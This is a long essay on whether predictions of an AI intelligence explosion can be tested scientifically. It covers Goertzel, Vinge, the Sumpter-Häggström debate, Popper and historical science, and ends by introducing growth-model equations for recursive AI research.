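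Their main argument is that laboratories today are short of good scientists, and it would be an implausible coincidence if science had also reached a separate limit, with experiments running as fast as nature allows. They expected that with twice as many scientists in the world, some would discover faster ways to experiment. They added that companies complain about the cost of research staff and not about the slowness of nature.

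This is a good reason to think that experiments can get faster, but the prediction requires research as a whole to become at least a hundred times faster. Suppose a project takes ten months, and the researchers spend nine of them thinking and one waiting for results. If an AGI thinks a thousand times faster but the wait stays the same, the project still takes just over a month, so research speeds up only about tenfold. For a hundredfold gain, the AGI would also have to cut the wait from a month to less than three days. Before the AGI arrived, the laboratory's managers would have complained about staff, as real companies do, because thinking took up nine-tenths of the time. Nobody could have told from those complaints how soon experiments would become the obstacle.

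Researchers can test this premise without waiting for an explosion. A laboratory could give some teams far more AI labour than others, keep their equipment the same, and measure how much sooner those teams finish. In AI research, the equipment is mainly the compute used to train and test new systems. If extra labour stopped helping after a tenfold gain, and the teams found no way to experiment faster, Loosemore and Goertzel's answer would look much weaker.

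### Faster thought and more copies

Loosemore and Goertzel's answers on software, bandwidth and light speed all rely on speed of thought. They argued that even if the AGI could not learn to think any better, it could think perhaps a thousand times faster, because neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond and electronic components are far quicker.

The first AGI, however, will presumably already run on electronic components. If it still thinks no faster than a person, it has used up silicon's speed advantage over neurons, and a further thousandfold gain would have to come from better chips or more efficient software. Loosemore and Goertzel called hardware speedup "mundane and reliable", but by 2005 chip makers were getting diminishing returns from making a single processor faster.

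Alternatively, the first AGI might think much faster than people from the start, as Claude already does in some programming tasks. The premise would then hold, but research should accelerate soon after the AGI begins work, and a long delay would count heavily against the prediction.

Copying may matter more than speed. Every human expert has to learn from scratch, whereas engineers could duplicate an expert AGI as often as they had machines to run it. Loosemore and Goertzel thought the explosion would start slowly if each copy needed a supercomputer, because the world could quickly build hundreds of those but not a million. Today's systems don't fit that scenario, because although training one takes an enormous number of chips, its owner can then run a great many copies on the same chips. This favours their side of the argument.

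Even so, they were more confident than their answers justify. If each of the six answers in the printed chapter had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the six were independent, the chance that all were right would be only 53 per cent. They are not independent, since three of them rely on faster thought, so a single mistake about speed could make all three wrong. Sandberg also warned that his list was incomplete, and it leaves out how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is central to economists' growth models. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves wrote that too many factors interact for "any kind of reliable conclusion to be reached", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there was no serious doubt.

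### Does experiment come before theory?

Goertzel joined the academic debate in 2007 with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, a response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and to Drew McDermott's critique of it. He described his own method more fully in the IEET essay, where he argued against what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. According to this idea, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety is highly likely to cause human extinction.

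Goertzel doubted that such a proof was possible. He proposed that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and scientists' helpers, and study how they think and behave. Researchers would then use the results and conceptual work to try to develop a solid theory of AGI. After that, humanity would decide whether to build a machine capable of a hard takeoff, to pause, or to do something else.

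Goertzel wanted to let "experiment and theory grow together" rather than put experiment first, and he objected to relying on theory alone. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, that facts have meaning only in some theoretical context. He thought a theory solid enough to guide the decision about whether to go further would have to wait for experiments.

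This method is safe only if the early AGIs do not take off. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AGI had "very obviously" shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that level. Someone who expects a weaker machine to take off suddenly will see the experiments themselves as the danger. The disagreement about method is therefore partly about speed. Small experiments cannot entirely settle it, because both sides would expect a long series of harmless early AGIs before a sudden takeoff.

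Goertzel also accepted that experiments on early AGIs may never reveal some things. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wrote of a "huge, almost surely irreducible uncertainty" in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. He told Muehlhauser that he did not feel confident making any assertions about such a system.

### What the experts expected

Goertzel has also helped to collect specialists' opinions as evidence. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned people attending a 2009 conference on AGI. The third author is Goertzel's father, Ted. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports 21 respondents. In a Turing test, a machine has to pass as human in conversation. The median answers put the chance of AI passing one at 10 per cent by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

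The survey also asked when AI would match a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and go beyond the human level. Respondents largely disagreed about the order of these milestones, except that the superhuman one would not come before the others. They moved their dates by only a few years when the survey asked them to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, but some of them read $1 billion because of a typing error, so this result is hard to interpret.

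Twenty-one people is a very small sample, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to think that AGI is achievable. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves called the sample biased. The survey also mostly concerns when the condition will be met, while their prediction is about what happens after that. Expert opinion on that question gave their prediction less support. In *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) acknowledged Bostrom's point that many surveyed experts expected a significant gap between human-level AGI and radically superhuman AGI.

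Goertzel expected AGI sooner than most respondents did. In the 2015 review he expected human-level AGI in one to two decades, or between 2025 and 2035. By early 2024 he was predicting both AGI and superintelligence in three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. If nobody has built an AGI by the end of 2035, both forecasts will have been wrong, but that will not count against the claim that an intelligence explosion follows AGI.

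### A test with a time limit

To refute Loosemore and Goertzel's prediction, someone would have to put a seed AGI to work in a laboratory and find that, after a set time, discovery was still far short of a hundred times its former pace, but Loosemore and Goertzel never said how long that time should be.

Goertzel came close to setting a time limit in 2015. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and Goertzel thought the gap would be "significantly less than 16 years", so 16 years is a generous limit. To reach 100H in that time, an AGI would have to double its intelligence about every two years and five months. An AGI that doubled its intelligence every five years would reach only about 9H. Loosemore and Goertzel would presumably still have called this an explosion in progress, but it would fall short of Goertzel's 2015 prediction. Goertzel was speaking only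 for himself in 2015, though, and like Vinge he gave no probability.

He also described a future in which the prediction, as it stands, would fail. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) took up Chalmers's suggestion that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or machines have stopped trying to create one. This might happen if people build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers, to prevent a singularity or delay it until they understand it better. In the 2011 essay on the same idea, the machine is perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Its designers give it a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence and instruct it to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

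A world with an AI Nanny could go two centuries without an explosion, even though it had a machine more capable than a seed AGI. Goertzel considered such a machine plausible, and was coming to think it might be the best option. Loosemore and Goertzel's prediction therefore needs an auxiliary assumption that nobody deliberately holds the process back. None of their limiting factors covers this. The assumption is reasonable, but a defender could later use it as an excuse by stretching it to include every safety rule that slowed a laboratory down.

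### Has a seed AGI arrived?

As of December 2026, AI systems do some of the work at AI laboratories. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the new code and leads about a quarter of AI research and development. Neither a household servant nor most people could do that. Someone who thinks the condition has been met could add that a few weaknesses should not disqualify a machine, since no human researcher is good at everything.

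But Loosemore and Goertzel required roughly the same broad set of intellectual abilities that humans have, and Claude is still weak at choosing goals, which is a large part of research. Where AI agents have to wait for human review, as Chen and Stratton found, human thought still sets the pace, which is what Loosemore and Goertzel meant by "growth as usual". The condition has probably not been met yet, although Claude's share of the work makes this less certain than it would have been a year ago. If it was met this year, it is far too early to conclude that no explosion will follow.

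The dispute could do more harm later. Suppose that AI systems carry out nearly all AI research from 2028 onwards, and that progress is still steady in 2044. A critic will say that a seed AGI arrived without causing an explosion. A defender can reply that the machines can't have been seed AGIs, because a real one would have brought more than growth as usual. If the defender accepts only an explosion as proof that a seed AGI has arrived, no amount of steady growth can contradict the prediction.

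As with Vinge's forecast, the remedy is to agree on a test in advance, but this test must not refer to growth. For example, judges could spend a year comparing an AI system's research plans and results with those of a laboratory's best staff, without knowing which were which. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that science typically counts something as evidence when the vast majority of scientists accept it as a real observation, so most of the field would need to trust the judges. If the system did as well as the staff, the sixteen years would begin, and no one could use slow progress afterwards to disqualify the system.

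## Can a claim about a single future event be scientific?

With an agreed definition and a trusted judge, people could at least say afterwards whether Vinge or Goertzel had been right. Some critics think the predictions would still not be scientific, because they concern a single event that hasn't happened. Two mathematicians in Sweden argued about this on a blog in October 2013, and each was partly right.

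### The chariot and the bomber

Readers of Olle Häggström's blog often told him that he took futurists too seriously. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, invited David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to make the case against futurists on the blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) found nothing logically wrong with the arguments he had read. He called them "nonsense" because he thought they had no connection with anything observed.

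Sumpter asks the reader to imagine watching the first chariot roll by in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago. The observer foresees horseless chariots, then flying ones, then bombs that wipe out whole cities. The neighbours say this is nonsense and that there is a harvest to bring in, so the observer builds a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops. Sumpter sides with the neighbours, even though the vision came true. He argues from Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence) that, given only a passing chariot, the waggon was so much more probable than the bomber that we can call the bomber nonsense.

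But the forecast that people will one day build bombers competes with the forecast that they never will, not with the forecast of waggons. Both waggons and bombers were built, and learning to build waggons probably helped people on the way to bombers. Sumpter's comparison shows that the waggon forecast was safer, but that doesn't refute the bomber forecast.

Suppose the observer gave bombers a probability of 1 per cent before the chariot appeared. A civilisation that will one day build bombers is almost certain to invent the wheel, and perhaps half of the civilisations that never build bombers also invent it. The likelihood ratio is then about 2, and the chariot raises the probability of bombers to just under 2 per cent. The chariot was therefore weak evidence, and the neighbours were right to be unimpressed unless they thought it was no evidence at all.

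Sumpter argues that a fair comparison of models has to average over everything uncertain in each one. A loose model spreads its probability over many outcomes, so each gets little. If one model gives equal probability to a hundred outcomes, another gives equal probability to only two of them, and one of those two occurs, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 1 in favour of the stricter model. This is a good reason to distrust a theory that would have fitted almost any data, but not to reject a forecast just because it concerns the distant future.

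Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He was agnostic about whether an explosion was likely and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He took Sumpter to be claiming both that the likelihood of an explosion is not a scientific topic and that an explosion is very unlikely. These claims are hard to reconcile, as he pointed out in a footnote, because if the topic is outside science, then so is the verdict "very unlikely".

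Häggström also denied that a much harder task must be much less probable. He had entered the Gothenburg half marathon 16 times and finished every time. Running the full 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, but he put his chance of finishing the next race at about 0.97 and his chance of reaching 500 metres at 0.995.

Sumpter replied in the comments that he had never meant to call an explosion very unlikely. He added that the race is predictable because there is a good model of runners, tested on Häggström and many people like him. This seems right. The race example shows that difficulty alone tells us little about probability, but an intelligence explosion has no record of earlier attempts comparable to those 16 finishes. Another reader offered a closer parallel. In 1919, someone could have argued that a flight to the moon was out of the question because Robert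 Goddard's rockets hardly flew straight for ten metres. People got there fifty years later because each rocket built on the ones before. Still, the reader could not see how anybody in 1919 could have judged the probability of a moon landing.

### Deducing the untested from the tested

Sumpter described science as a loop in which people build models, test the predictions against data and revise the models. Häggström accepted this as a fair description but argued that a claim can belong to the loop without anyone testing it directly. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a newborn baby would not survive thirty minutes immersed in fuming nitric acid. Nobody has tested this, but the evidence for it is overwhelming because it follows from well-established chemistry and physiology.

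Climate projections work the same way. Nobody in 2013 could check a claim about the climate many decades ahead, but climatologists deduce such claims from things they can check, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the way water vapour amplifies warming. Häggström thought that "an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100" could have the same scientific standing. That claim was also based on data, including the growth of hardware performance, the fact that the laws of nature have produced intelligent life at least once, and research on biases in human thinking.

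This is a good answer to the charge that the subject is unscientific in principle. It does much less to support the prediction, because the conclusion of a deduction is no better supported than its least-tested premise. Suppose an argument needs six independent premises, five with a probability of 99 per cent and one with a probability of 30 per cent. The chance that all six are true is about 29 per cent, and proving the first five beyond doubt would raise it only to 30 per cent.

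Every premise in the nitric acid case is about as certain as anything in science. Häggström's data on an intelligence explosion support premises that few sceptics dispute, such as that hardware has improved and that matter can be intelligent. The weak premise is that machines which improve machines will keep finding improvements fast enough for progress to run away. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised believers for assuming such growth on too little evidence. Häggström himself called the return on "cognitive investment", or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, a key part of the problem, and he said that climate projections stood on incomparably firmer ground.

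So the claim has the form of a scientific one but, in 2013, had little of the support. That combination is not strange. Norton notes that for most of its history the atomic theory was unfalsifiable, because it posited things far too small to detect. It was a plausible speculation with no significant evidence behind it until the nineteenth century, and he thinks it would have been crude to class it with séance spirits. Dowsing for water, by contrast, is easy to falsify and has been falsified repeatedly, but this doesn't make it any more scientific. Norton would ask how much evidence supports a proposal, which can range from none to a great deal.

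### Too many models, too little data

In the comments, Sumpter more or less agreed that support comes in degrees. He reserved the word "nonsense" for anything below a threshold, such as one a committee might apply when it has limited money for research. He mainly replied that he would not know how to start. He did not know whether to model bioengineering, extrapolate Moore's law, or study the latest programs for playing the quiz game *Jeopardy!*. Any model he built would have many parameters that nobody could estimate, so he would end up with many plausible models, only some of which predicted an explosion.

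This is his best argument. Suppose a forecaster considers ten models equally plausible, and four of them lead to an intelligence explosion. The forecaster reports a probability of 40 per cent. A colleague then splits one of the four into two variants and counts them separately. The probability becomes 5 out of 11, or 45 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about machines. When there is so little data, a probability partly depends on how somebody drew up the list of models.

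But the argument counts equally against confident disbelief, since a sceptic's low figure also comes from a list. It also depends on the evidence available at the time. Models that agree about the distant future may disagree about next year, so observation can begin to rule some of them out. In 2013 nobody could measure how much AI speeds up AI research because the effect was so small, but Claude now does some of that research, so someone can at least try to measure it.

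Sumpter contrasted the literature on the intelligence explosion with the work of Charles Darwin, who sailed round the world for five years and questioned farmers about breeding before he sketched his tree of life. He suggested that anyone who doubted the difference should open *On the Origin of Species* and see how much of it discusses data. The advice is sound, but the comparison is a little unfair, because Darwin was explaining something that had already happened and had left evidence in rocks and on islands. An event that is still to come has left no such evidence to collect.

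Sumpter also recommended talking to researchers at a machine learning conference, and reported that computer science was in many ways "in crisis at its lack of progress" in the area. This now looks wrong, but it was still the right kind of claim to bring to the argument, because later events could disprove it.

By the end, Häggström thought they differed mainly about how much theory a science may build on limited data. He was willing to allow more theory because the future of humanity might be at stake, and he noted that climate research received at least a thousand times as much money as research on an intelligence explosion. The importance of a question is a good reason to fund research on it, but it doesn't make any particular answer more probable. Readers should be as strict with a theory about human extinction as with any other theory.

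### Who has to prove what?

Sumpter wrote that it was up to Häggström to provide data, and Häggström thought that was fair. He was less patient three years later, when two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, gave a seminar attacking the idea that superintelligent machines might arrive within a century or so. In 2017 Häggström described their approach as "vulgopopperianism". A vulgopopperian knows some of Popper's work, likes his example of the swans, and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on whichever hypothesis he dislikes.

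In that example, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", whereas no number of white ones can prove it. Häggström set out two hypotheses about machines:

- H1: superintelligence is hard to achieve, and human technology will not be able to reach it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy to achieve, and human technology will be able to reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

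A vulgopopperian who dislikes H2 treats a superintelligent machine as the black swan. On this view, H1 stands until somebody builds one, and any evidence for H2 shows only a "mere logical possibility". Häggström said that Lappin and Dubhashi argued in much the same way. After mentioning one potential complication, they dismissed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware.

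Häggström then imagined an opponent with the reverse prejudice. This person argues that if H2 is false, there must be some definite obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that nobody can find a superintelligent design except by searching blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until someone shows what the obstacle is, the opponent accepts H2 and says the evidence for H1 shows only a logical possibility. Häggström thought this reasoning exactly as arbitrary as that of his colleagues, and concluded that both hypotheses need evidence.

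I would be easy to misread this as a claim that the two are equally probable.

Häggström's rule requires evidence from each side, including the side that considers the event improbable, and leaves open what the evidence will show. Dubhashi had compared worries about AI with the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that the physicists Giddings and Mangano had given strong arguments that the danger at CERN was small, and that nobody had done the same for superintelligence.

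Setting a date makes the hypotheses easier to test, because a superintelligence will either exist by 2100 or not, and the asymmetry in the swan example mostly disappears. But both hypotheses are about what people *could* build, so a defender of either can explain away an unfavorable outcome. If somebody builds a superintelligence in 2090, a defender of H1 can call it extreme luck, and if nobody has built one by 2100, a defender of H2 can say that wars or regulations slowed progress.

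Häggström was less even-handed about the evidence from existing AI systems. Dubhashi had complained that talk of self-improving machines ignored the state of AI, and Häggström answered in the comments that such arguments concern what might happen after a breakthrough, perhaps in the distant future. That is true, but if rapid progress would have raised the probability of H2, then slow progress must have lowered it, at least slightly. Anyone who dismissed the weak systems of 2017 as irrelevant therefore cannot consistently count the strong systems of 2026 as support for H2.

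### Prediction and prophecy

Popper had a different reason to object to forecasts like Vinge's. He distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, of the form "Y will take place". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he considered the conditional kind typical of science. Saying that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy in Popper's sense, while saying that a shelter needs buttresses on its north side to survive a typhoon is a technological prediction, a conditional kind that engineers use constantly. The Mises Institute reduces the technological form to "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B.

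Astronomers make successful prophecies, such as the dates of eclipses, by combining conditional laws with the current positions of the sun, moon and Earth. Popper argued that this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and that modern society is none of these. He called the belief that history follows predictable laws *historicism*, and considered Marx its most important proponent.

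Vinge and Goertzel made claims of both kinds:

| Claim | Form | In Popper's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: people will create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Y will happen | Prophecy |
| Vinge, 1993: nobody will be able to stop it | Y will happen whatever people do | Prophecy, of the kind Popper most disliked |
| Vinge, 2007: if software cannot use better hardware, demand for hardware will fall | If X, then Y | Conditional prediction |
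| Loosemore and Goertzel, 2012: an explosion will very likely follow a seed AGI | If X, then probably Y | Conditional prediction with no time limit |
| Goertzel, 2024: AGI and superintelligence will arrive in three to eight years | Y will happen | Prophecy |
| Goertzel, 2010: to get a solid theory of AGI, build early AGIs and study them | If you want A, do B | Technological prediction |

Popper's two standards, falsifiability and conditional form, rank these claims in opposite orders. Vinge's prophecy is much easier to check because it has a deadline, but Loosemore and Goertzel's claim does rather better on the second standard because it is conditional.

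The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon noted that people sometimes make predictions because they want to know what will happen, and sometimes because they want to test a theory. Someone who thinks that every loose object in an aeroplane cabin moves backwards as the plane accelerates can test the idea with a helium balloon, which in fact moves forwards, without having any interest in the balloon itself. People do want to know whether Vinge's forecast is true, but no worked-out theory produced the date, so a failure in 2030 would show that he was wrong about the date and little about why.

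The philosopher Mark Silcox applies Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy to the singularity in "Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity", a chapter of the collection *Minding the Future*. He places speculation about the singularity in a "border zone" between the two. People would build the machines, which makes it a matter of engineering, but writers also treat the singularity as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason, and engineers can't plan for something they are unable to understand. The engineering mostly concerns the singularity's arrival, and the limits of reason mostly concern its aftermath. What people can build is open to technological prediction, while Popper's further argument, that nobody can foretell future knowledge, applies most strongly to claims about what comes afterwards.

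The weakest part of Loosemore and Goertzel's conditional is the gap between the first seed AGI and the explosion, which might last sixteen years. During those years the laboratory would depend on investors, governments and the supply of chips, whereas the solar system is largely isolated from outside influences. The claim would be closer to Popper's model if it listed those conditions, as in "if a seed AGI has so much compute and nobody restricts its work, research will run a hundred times faster within sixteen years".

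### Laws and trends

Popper thought historicists went wrong mainly by mistaking trends for laws. A law holds everywhere and always, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and those conditions are easy to overlook. Masrani uses this distinction in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* to answer Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who held that predicting the climate and predicting advanced AI "differ in degree but not in kind". Masrani argues that climate projections rest on physical laws, while forecasts of AI rest on trends such as Moore's law, and trends stop, just as a child's growth does.

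The reply is right about Moore's law and much of Vinge's 1993 argument. But the contrast is too sharp, because a projection for 2100 also depends on how much carbon people will emit, which no law of physics determines. In an appendix, Masrani relays the statistician Nate Silver's observation that the United Nations climate panel treated only two of its many findings as absolutely certain, both close to basic physics. Climatologists deal with the rest by making conditional projections, which estimate how much the temperature will rise if emissions follow a certain path.

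Forecasters of AI can also make conditional claims, and economists who model the growth of AI research already do, such as "if research becomes harder no faster than a given rate, progress will accelerate". Climatologists base their conditional predictions on laws that people have tested for more than a century, while these economists rely on equations fitted to much less evidence. That looks like a difference of degree after all, though a very large one.

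Popper also wrote that a historicist can be recognised by an inability to imagine the conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear, a test that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length. Vinge passes easily because his Age of Failed Dreams scenario describes such conditions. Loosemore and Goertzel do less well, since they had an answer to every limit they considered.

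In the same passages, Popper argues that life on Earth and human society have each developed only once, and that watching a single process cannot help us foresee its future. However carefully someone observes one caterpillar, the observations will not reveal that it will turn into a butterfly. This is true if the person only watches, but in the seventeenth century the naturalist Jan Swammerdam cut caterpillars open and found the beginnings of wings under the skin. He already knew about butterflies, which must have helped him recognise the wings. Even so, studying how a thing works can reveal what a record of its past behaviour cannot, and the case for an intelligence explosion is stronger when it concerns the mechanism of AI research than when it extrapolates from past trends.

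### Asteroids and other unrepeatable events

Scientists study many things that happened only once. Nobody saw the extinction of the dinosaurs, and nobody can rerun it, but geologists have successfully tested explanations of it. Two philosophers have described how this kind of testing works without making falsification the standard.

Elliott Sober proposes testing hypotheses by comparing them, which doesn't require the event to recur. He has used this method to examine whether all living things share a common ancestor, a question about a single history. He also warns against the common mistake of thinking a hypothesis is probable because it would make an observation probable. Gremlins bowling in the attic would very probably cause rumbling, but hearing rumbling doesn't make it probable that gremlins are up there. Similarly, someone who points out that an imminent intelligence explosion would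 fit the latest advances has so far shown only that it would make such advances likely.

Sober also requires that a tester have some reason to accept the auxiliary assumptions that does not depend on the hypotheses under test or on the observation itself. He applied this to the claim that an intelligent designer made the human eye. To say how probable the eye's features are on that claim, one has to know what the designer wanted. Assuming that the designer wanted exactly these features does not help, because an assumption chosen that way could make any eye fit. Similarly, someone who says that an intelligence explosion would begin with exactly the gains in coding that AI has made since 2024 needs support for this from something other than those gains, such as records of how quickly other kinds of research became harder. This requirement would rule out many bad arguments, even if Lutz is right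 that Sober's own conditions are too weak.

Carol Cleland has studied how geologists and palaeontologists work. In her account, they assemble several rival explanations of a past event and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. They rarely make a prediction and then try to refute it. For the extinction of the dinosaurs, the rival explanations included disease, a changing climate, volcanoes and an asteroid or comet impact. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction was unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. Disease would not explain the iridium, and although volcanoes might, later researchers also found quartz grains deformed by the kind of shock that an impact produces, and eventually a huge buried crater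 in Mexico.

Norton makes a related point about evolutionary biology, whose evidence consists mostly of fossils, DNA and the distribution of species. He thinks that biologists who defend it as a source of successful predictions understate the case for it.

Science can study unrepeatable events, or all this work would be impossible. So it is not a serious objection that an intelligence explosion may happen only once. A much more serious objection is that it lies in the future, so there are no traces of it yet.

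Drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland argues that an event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer it. For example, a few pieces of glass from almost any part of the floor are enough to show that a window broke. To predict the break a minute earlier, an observer would have had to know about the children, the ball, the direction of the throw and whether anyone was about to catch it, and missing a single fact could have made the prediction wrong. Anyone trying to predict an intelligence explosion faces the same difficulty. Precursors may exist, but they are fewer than traces and harder to read. Volcanologists can interpret the tremors before an eruption because they have records of earlier eruptions, but nobody has records of earlier intelligence explosions.

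A slow transition could be partly tested while it was under way. If AI systems had begun to speed up their own development, the early stages would leave traces in laboratory records, and researchers could compare explanations of those records much as Cleland describes. This would test whether an acceleration had begun, but any claim about how far it would go would still be a forecast.

### The charge of faith

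Some critics think that people believe in the singularity for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls it science fiction's "faith-based initiative". Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. He may well be right about the history, but the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for harmony in the planets' orbits partly because he thought God had put it there, and his laws of planetary motion still hold. Geraci's history does weaken one kind of evidence. If the culture would lead many people to expect a singularity whether or not one was coming, then the number of people who expect it is very weak evidence that one is coming.

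Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a more careful version of the charge in 2012. They considered beliefs about events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time. Philosophers have mostly examined such beliefs in the case of Christian miracles, so the three took their standards from that work. A believer might offer a rationalist argument, which reasons step by step from secure premises, or an empirical one, which rests on observed evidence. They found that the case for the singularity met neither standard. They concluded that its believers were fideists, people who believe on faith, but not that the singularity won't come.

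As part of their case, they attack Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it. They argue that the premise isn't certain, because human minds might be information-processing machines of a more powerful kind than any ordinary computer. If so, one could prove that AI running on ordinary computers would never reach the human level.

The prediction of an intelligence explosion is certainly not proven, but a person can hold an uncertain belief without holding it on faith. Most of what people believe about next year's weather or the safety of a new bridge is also unproven. Replying in the same volume, the futurist Michael Anissimov objected that decades of cognitive science suggest the brain can be understood as an ordinary, if massively parallel, computer. The three critics had raised the possibility that it can't but gave little reason to think so, and Häggström's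 imaginary opponent would have called this a mere logical possibility.

In the best reply, Vinge agreed that pure rationalism cannot establish the singularity, and remarked that it is not much use outside mathematics anyway. Science ideally combines reasoning with experiments that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, but he thought people discussing future progress in engineering could rarely do this and had to rely on scenarios and symptoms instead. He allowed that some of the people involved might be acting on faith, but did not think this was bad in entrepreneurs, who would otherwise attempt less.

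This reply works for anyone who actually watches the symptoms and changes their mind accordingly. The charge of faith is about how a person holds a belief, so it can be fair to one believer and unfair to another who expects the same thing. Vinge published lists of what he would see if he was wrong, which people don't usually do for an article of faith. Goertzel is a mixed case, since he wanted experiments to guide the whole enterprise but was more certain of the explosion than his arguments justified.

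The three critics' better complaint was that believers never explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge answered with what he had called "weak superhumanity" in 1993, which is a machine that can pass the Turing test, run at a much higher speed. He expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed, but this gave the discussion a goal as specific as Turing's, at least about speed. It doesn't specify whether the faster machine would have better ideas.

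The critics also proposed a milestone: a machine that could write a program when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought the computers of 2012 could probably do this about as well as people. Coding models now do it routinely. Their success does little to distinguish an intelligence explosion from progress that levels off, but both sides could recognise it as a sign of progress, and a believer who had expected machines to fail at the task for another fifty years would have had to reconsider.

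## What do growth models say the outcome depends on?

Economists have built models in which a single number stands for what Häggström called the return on "cognitive investment". Progress speeds up if the number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

### A chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Goertzel criticised. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated the intelligence explosion as a problem about reinvestment. An AI can work on improving AI, and the improved AI can do the same. He asked whether the returns would be large enough to keep the process going.

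To illustrate the question, he described the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. The last pull brought k to 1.0006, and the level began doubling every two minutes. When the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, the level had doubled fourteen times, to about 16,000 times where it started.

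Someone extrapolating only from the earlier readings would have expected the level to settle again. Fermi knew it would not, because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate k. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands thinking machines nearly as well, and that an AI need not behave like a pile of uranium. He hoped only to estimate roughly whether k is below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

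He described a scenario for each possibility. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in ability requires vastly more computing power than the last, so millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's work and the economy grows faster, but people have time to react. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or takes over more hardware, and improves greatly before anyone could build a new chip factory.

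Yudkowsky expected the explosion, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to reach *Homo erectus*. He also listed evidence that seems to favour the fizzle, such as chess, where exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in a program's Elo rating. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a given opponent. Measured by those odds, the returns no longer look poor. Vinge's logarithmic rule had the same problem, and a usable model has to specify its unit of progress first.

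The economist Robin Hanson objected more broadly that it is too easy to invent new abstractions about the far future, and that people should first show that an abstraction is useful on things they can already observe. Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on a hidden "difficulty" of improving chips and software, which nobody had measured. Hanson's demand is fair, and the economists' model partly meets it.

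### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 as a description of innovation in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do when running it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

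growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, such as 6 per cent a month, and the constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes the benefit of extra researchers. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same research effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

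While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a laboratory hires. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

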